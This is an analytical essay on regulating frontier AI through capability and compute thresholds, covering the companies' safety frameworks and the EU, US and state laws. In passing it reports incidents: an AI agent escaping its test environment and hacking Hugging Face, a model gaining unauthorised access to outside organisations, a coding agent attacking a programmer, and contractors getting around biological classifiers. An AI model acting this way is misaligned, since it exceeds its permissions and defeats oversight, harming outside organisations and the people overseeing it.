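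METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse where success called for judgement. For instance, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark is therefore an uncertain guide to how well a model does other work.

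Ordinary tests go out of date even faster. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, an exam-style test published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A rule that applied only to models scoring 95% would therefore never take effect, however capable the models became.

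The more informative tests of dangerous abilities involve people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulation in which novices attempt the central steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without. The testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

Such trials often end with a company saying that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, largely because the samples are small. Suppose 3 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 6 of another 20 succeed with it. The model seems to add 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +40, so the model might be useless or might nearly quadruple the success rate. Narrowing the margin to 10 points either way would take about 130 people in each group, and testers would still have to assume that a simulation with harmless materials resembles the real task.

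A company can also prove that a model has an ability far more easily than it can prove that the model lacks it. Completing a task demonstrates the ability, but a model that fails may do better with a different prompt, better tools or more time. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for tightening its safeguards around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A rule that takes effect only on proof of danger would rarely do so before the ability was plain, while one that takes effect whenever a company can't rule the ability out would produce many false alarms.

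Test results also come late. Testers prefer to wait until a model has finished most of its reinforcement learning, because that stage can change the result. They also have to recruit participants, run the trials and mark the work. By then the company has paid for the training and wants to release the model, and its staff may have been using it for months. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The last of them scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A regulator that tests models only at release would learn of any danger they posed inside the company after it had begun.

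### How fast capabilities are advancing

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because models eventually score near the maximum on any single test. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year.

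Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it compared, apparently because of reasoning models. In an earlier analysis, it dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found a similar one in METR's time horizons in October 2024. There is fairly good agreement that progress sped up, but less about whether it will speed up again.

Regulators can't use the index to time a rule precisely. The confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is about five and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. The index also averages over many skills, so a model could become much better at biology without its score rising much.

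The latest dispute is about whether AI is now speeding up AI research. METR examined this inside Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

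The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. Anthropic may have introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up once, in 2024, when the company introduced this method, and progress in Anthropic's sped up once, by a similar amount, in late 2025.

The two accounts imply different lead times. If each company gets a single boost, the present rate is a fair guide to next year's. If AI is accelerating its own development, a lead time calculated from the present rate is too long, and the error grows as the work becomes more automated. The public data probably aren't enough yet to tell which account is right, so a cautious regulator would plan for the faster case.

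### What outsiders can check

The companies hold the most useful evidence on that question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where something was missing, but readers have to trust METR for the rest. A judge would have to do the same unless the law let the court see the full version.

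Outside review can still be worthwhile under such terms. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey asking staff how much AI sped up their work, which had too few respondents and loosely worded questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

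Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three further indicators that the company could report regularly: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. This share is a more direct measure of the feared acceleration in AI development than any test score, and it rose very quickly. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an outside body would need to repeat it before anyone based a legal duty on it. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk staff.

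How a company divides its computing power may be the easiest of these measures to audit. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the user and the purpose. A regulator could then see how much computing power goes into making models more capable and how much into serving customers. They argue that, with extra safeguards, the error would stay at about 6% even if a company tried to cheat, but nobody has yet tried the design on an unwilling company. Still, the proposal suggests that compute may remain useful for longer as a measure of what a company is doing than as a measure of how dangerous one model is.

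### The record of AI forecasts

Every lead time in these examples depends on a forecast of how fast an indicator will rise, so it matters how good such forecasts have been. The largest scored set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on questions about politics and economics. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

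| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Top score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress. The superforecasters expected the Olympiad result in about 2035, ten years later than it happened, and the specialists expected it in about 2030. Earlier forecasts, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021, also underestimated progress on MATH. The forecasters expected a top score of about 13% a year later, and the actual score was 50%. However, progress in making models resist deliberately misleading inputs was somewhat slower than they expected.

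Extending a trend line has worked better than asking a panel. METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, and CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that several later models reached the predicted task lengths one to three months early. That error is small compared with ten years, although the forecasts covered a much shorter period.

Trend lines can also overestimate progress. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on past data and used the best one to predict that leading systems would fix 87% of the software bugs in a standard test by the start of 2026. The best widely reported score then was about 81%. By contrast, Mowshowitz judges from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI research is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought extreme.

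Forecasts err in both directions, but the large errors predict progress too late. A regulator should therefore calculate lead time from the fastest rate the recent data support, and should be suspicious when a panel predicts a reassuringly distant date. In choosing the rate, the regulator should give more weight to the harm of acting late, without assuming that every trend will accelerate.

The Remote Labor Index shows how little warning a sensible test can give. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The score had risen more than 16-fold in about a year, doubling every three months. The first score gave hardly any basis for predicting this increase, because a test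 that every system fails reveals little about which ones are close to succeeding.

In Anthropic's results, two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. If a regulator had set a warning level of 25% and a danger level of 40%, neither model would have reached the warning level, and Fable 5.2 would have passed both levels at once. Unless another model had scored between those levels, the regulator's only chance of a warning would have been to see results from Fable 5.2 during its training.

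## What AI companies did when models reached their own thresholds

Since 2025, AI companies have had to act on test results as uncertain as these, following if-then commitments they wrote into their own safety frameworks. Several models have now reached a threshold or come close to one. Most of the evidence about what happened next comes from the companies.

### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a threat, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The company then describes a level of capability that would make the threat much worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one such level at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Tests during development should give warning before a model reaches that level. Anthropic's chief executive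 and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision about what the results mean. If they conclude that a model has reached the level, or that they can't rule it out, the company applies stronger safeguards. For biological weapons these include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

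Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, drawing on work by METR, then called ARC Evals. That version required tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from the threshold. At the 24-fold annual growth calculated earlier, that buffer gives about seven months of lead time.

Anthropic abandoned the buffer within a year. In October 2024 it reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. The second version of the policy dropped the sixfold figure. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because staff had been spending their time on frequent testing instead of improving the tests.

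OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). They agreed to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable without further safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

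Some of the frameworks lack capability thresholds or conditions for halting work on a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) cites METR's comparison of twelve frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting its development.

### The precautionary activations of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards that it had never used before, although it had not shown that the model could help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic (2026) later described this as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory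 trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish.

OpenAI reached the same position two months later, in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the system as "High" in biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added monitors that check conversations for hazardous biology. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests couldn't rule out that the models could give novices such help.

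Both companies acted on evidence that fell well short of proof, which made sense because the measures were cheap. Anthropic says it adopted its safeguards at reasonable cost, and they let it sell the model instead of withholding it.

Anthropic did not apply its announced safeguards everywhere, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that the classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that hired them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker.

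Anthropic later had one of its models search the old conversations, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

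For these users, the safeguard took effect about eleven months later than the announcement suggested. Anthropic overlooked this gap when it wrote its February 2026 risk report, and has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

### Cyber capability in April 2026

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In April 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and restricted access to it.

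Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from the same month, reportedly scored higher on the same independent test, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's May 2025 policy listed sophisticated cyber attacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and that the February 2026 version dropped the category, although Anthropic kept testing for it.

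Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, giving access only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The Next Web reports that the project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month.

So Anthropic, without a rule, took a precaution at least as strong as the one OpenAI took under its rule. This is a reason not to judge a developer's caution by its written thresholds. But OpenAI's customers and critics could know beforehand what a High rating would lead to. Nobody could have predicted Anthropic's decision from its policy, or accused it of a breach if it had decided differently. The same will be true of the next model with similar abilities.

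A few contractors also got around the restriction by exploiting a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

Comparing companies by their thresholds would be difficult even if all of them had one for cyber attacks. A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which depends on what attackers would do with it. OpenAI's threshold is based on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

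### The threshold for automated AI research

The threshold crossing with the widest consequences concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, this threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI capabilities advance at double the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the difference. For this second condition, the pace must also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed much.

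Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. Suppose more computing power and better methods each normally bring a threefold gain a year, or ninefold together. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling every researcher's output might fall well short of that.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. In August the company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from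 figures in the unredacted report, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. METR's October estimate, mentioned earlier, was far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. In an assessment published the day before, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, Anthropic can count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

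This is a rare example of an organisation declaring, on the basis of a forecast, that its own trigger had been met. Allowing this made sense because by the time test scores reveal faster progress, the research behind that progress is finished. Anthropic had admitted in the prospectus a week earlier that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't judge the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, and that its redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts METR had seen.

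The consequences so far are modest. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, carry out ambitious security research, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It also planned to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that works better than paying outsiders to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed that goal on 6 October, almost three months early and before it declared the threshold met.

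The policy lists the more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow them alone. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its determination on future models, so it is unclear whether this requirement applies yet. The company said in November that it was still evaluating the implications. When it updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4, from July, was still in force.

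### How the companies revised their frameworks

Anthropic has published a log of its changes with a reason for most of them, so its revisions are the easiest to follow:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far from a threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Capability thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
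| May 2025 | Stopped requiring Level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Theft by staff adds little to the biological risk at that level |
| February 2026 | Replaced the general promise to pause with narrower ones | One company pausing alone may not make the world safer |
| May 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for novel weapons from models that "significantly help" to models that "functionally substitute" for rare experts | The new wording better tracks the threat |
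| July 2026 | Ruled out counting AI's contribution towards the research threshold if it merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere | The threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement |

The February 2026 revision attracted the most criticism. Anthropic accepted in its original policy that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the 2026 revision the policy's most significant update yet.

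Anthropic now promises to delay a model past the research threshold in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that case, and it will wait until its protections match theirs. In any other situation, including probably the most likely one, in which a competitor is close behind and less careful, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

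OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than that developer. The revision retains a commitment to halt development of any model that reaches the Critical level until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind states in its September 2025 framework that its measures will protect society only if other developers do about as much.

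Some revisions added thresholds or oversight. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and began handling it under its ordinary usage rules. Five months later, however, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of its board, the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. According to The Next Web, the trust had not used that power by August.

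### Learning, or moving the line

Anthropic presents its revisions as lessons from experience, and some of them clearly are. When it wrote the first policy, language models were essentially chat programs, and nobody had tried to run a company by such rules. The sixfold buffer required more precision than the tests had. Some of the later safety levels might have required protection against the most capable state attackers, which a RAND study that Anthropic cites calls "currently not possible". A company that had promised such protection could keep that promise only by stopping development while its competitors continued. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, although many readers took the promise to pause as unconditional.

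The case for the other reading rests on timing. Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard eight days before it first had to meet that standard. Two weeks after reporting that it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the research threshold, it gave up its general promise to pause. It revised that threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the assessment date of its next risk report.

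The change to the biological threshold is the hardest to defend. In the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but concluded that they did not meet the new definition. They might well have met the one it replaced in May. Even if the new wording, "functionally substitute", describes the danger better, the company changed the definition when its models were close to meeting the old one.

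The July change looks more like learning. Suppose progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5 without AI, but help from AI kept it at 10. AI would have doubled the pace relative to that slowdown, but progress would be no faster than before, so there would be little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. Anthropic also declared this threshold met four months after revising it, which suggests it had not moved the threshold out of reach.

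Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" but credits it for admitting this openly instead of breaking them quietly later. That is fair, and the criticism is possible because Anthropic published the old wording, the new wording and the dates. Staff can have sound technical reasons for every change and still look harder for reasons to loosen a rule when it is about to burden them.

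### Speed and outside enforcement

The companies acted faster than any legislature has. Anthropic had its biological safeguards ready when it released Claude Opus 4 because it had started early, publishing an outline of them in October 2024, seven months before the release. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology, and it acted on that expectation a month later. The AI provisions in American statutes mentioned earlier each took more than a year to pass.

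A regulator could copy the early preparation, for instance by specifying safeguards before any model needs them, but the low standard of proof would be harder to copy. Anthropic's staff only had to persuade their own executives that they could not rule out a danger. A regulator that relied on the same argument to restrict an unwilling company's model might lose in court under a statute like the one in the Benzene case.

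In each case the company that set the threshold also ran most of the tests, interpreted the results, chose the safeguards and could rewrite the rule. Anthropic's board, for example, can approve a new version of the policy after consulting the trust, and publish it on the day it takes effect. A company that acts as its own regulator has no reason to hide results from the regulator or dispute the threshold, so its good conduct is weak evidence of how it would respond to a threshold set by someone else.

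The safeguards were also affordable, because classifiers let the companies keep selling their models. No company in these cases stopped training a model because its safeguards weren't ready. Withholding Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic the most in lost sales, but no threshold required it. In June 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with the US government, which used export controls to make it withdraw two later models.

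## What AI laws require when a model crosses a threshold

Legislators have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into law, usually with training compute as the threshold. This removes one weakness of the frameworks, because a company can't rewrite a statute a week before its next risk assessment. The laws mostly require a developer to notify an authority, publish documents and report accidents, which is much less demanding than a pause.

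| Law | Threshold | Who has to notice | What follows automatically | What officials may decide | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against developers since August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | The developer, though the Commission can also act on its own | Notice within two weeks, risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports | Evaluations, fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
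| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer | Reports on training, security and test results | No power to stop a model | The Commerce Department |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer | Published safety documents, incident reports within 15 days | Penalties of up to $1 million | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | The state legislature |
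| Illinois's SB 315, enacted in mid-2026 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer | Much the same, plus outside audits from 2028 | Penalties | The state legislature |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that most estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. Developers therefore can't get under the threshold by moving work to a later stage of training.

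Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition or the day the developer learns that it will, whichever comes first. According to Recital 112, developers usually know early because they reserve computing power well before training.

Suppose a company decides to train a model with 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and starts the same day. At full speed, the run passes 10^25 FLOP after about five weeks and ends after a year. The company must notify the Commission by the end of the second week, about three weeks before the model crosses the threshold and almost a year before training ends. This legal duty depends on a forecast, although the forecast is the company's own plan and the duty is only to send a notice.

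The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. The Commission can also classify a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk, based on its abilities or number of users. This partly makes up for the weaknesses of compute as an indicator, but only if someone tells the Commission about the model. A developer that disagrees with the classification can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

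Once a model is in the class, its developer must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have chosen to comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits them to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment could stop a model, but developers write and apply the criteria themselves, much as they did under their own frameworks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

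The Commission can also act on a warning from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Suspicion is a low standard of evidence, but a majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That means 31 experts if every seat is filled. The Commission then decides whether to investigate.

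Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest powers. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

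No test score or amount of compute obliges the Commission to use these powers. As with the older triggers in banking and public health, only the least burdensome response is automatic. A ban would also need the kind of scientific assessment that the *Pfizer* ruling requires.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by "delegated act", without a new statute. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. That is quick for legislation, but the figure was still 10^25 in July 2026, two years after the Act's adoption. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, it fell about 36-fold in that time.

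### How the Commission has used its powers

Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In July 2026, before enforcement began, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

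*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the hack from a company blog post. An authority that depends on developers to report their own threshold crossings and accidents will often find out this way. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower channel, which gives it at least one other source.

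The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models are in the systemic-risk class. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

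By October the EU AI Office had also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that officials found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The scientific panel, whose members took office in June, held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions about every case of a model breaching containment.

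On 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission had therefore used its power to ask questions, but not its power to restrict or withdraw a model.

More than four months had passed since the hack, about as long as METR's time horizons take to double. The comparison is a little unfair to a small office with new powers. The European Commission also describes informal technical dialogue as its "first tool of choice", so it may have obtained changes that outsiders can't see. But its most pointed questions came after models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the EU has so far enforced an anticipatory law mainly in a reactive way.

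### The American reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the US government their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how the model had done in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

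Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Officials could therefore learn which companies were able to cross the threshold before a developer reported crossing it.

The Commerce Department could change these numbers itself. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A president can create a threshold much faster than Congress can, but the next president can remove it in a day, and this reporting duty lasted less than 15 months.

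### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have since passed laws with the same 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first, in September 2025. A developer with a model above the threshold must publish a report on each new model at release and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

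Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of this codifies what the large companies already claimed to do. But a company now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. That would have made the old promises to pause more serious. A company may still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So it could legally raise a capability threshold shortly before a model reaches it, as Anthropic's critics accuse it of doing. The maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier.

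Legislators in California and New York had tried to go further. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on condition that the legislature amend it. The March 2026 amendment removed the ban and, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California".

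Illinois closely copied the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly outside audit. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed this one despite the audit requirement.

The best argument for such laws is that they produce the missing evidence, which is also the argument Casper and colleagues make for process rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes the same case for SB 53. But SB 53 doesn't give California officials the power to delay a model after reading an alarming report about it. The state would first have to pass another law, and the harm could occur before it did.

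A developer may also have less to report than legislators expected. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the duties that apply to each frontier model may not cover them. The EU's rules probably do, because their threshold is ten times lower.

The federal government may still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which threatens to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with weakening AI laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it didn't stop these three. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still lists a federal challenge among the risks.

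### Would the reporting rules catch real incidents?

Laws that rely on reports need a good definition of what to report. Gomez and colleagues wrote their own set of eight criteria, which includes the always-notify list described earlier, and tested it on ten cases. An assessor goes through the criteria in order. They cover whether AI was a cause, whether the case shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is reversible, and whether the case was a near miss. The assessor then decides whether to escalate the case to international coordination, send an alert, or discard it.

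Five cases led to escalation, two to an alert and three to nothing:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Spies linked to China use Claude to break into computer systems | Escalate |
| Users make sexual images of real people with Grok, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A Russian campaign mass-produces fake news with AI | Escalate |
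| Russian-linked websites plant disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents exposes 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Police stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| An army reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later commits a school shooting | Discard |

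The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as the espionage. They worked less well for harm that builds up. A single fake image scores 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the 4 that escalation requires. Gomez and colleagues escalated the Grok case only by assessing all the images together.

Gomez and colleagues use this exercise and a reading of the laws to criticise four patterns in the design of the EU's rules and SB 53. The most important pattern for anticipatory regulation is that most of the triggers require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only when it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the developer may never learn of that harm. They found only one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't depend on harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer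 to get around controls.

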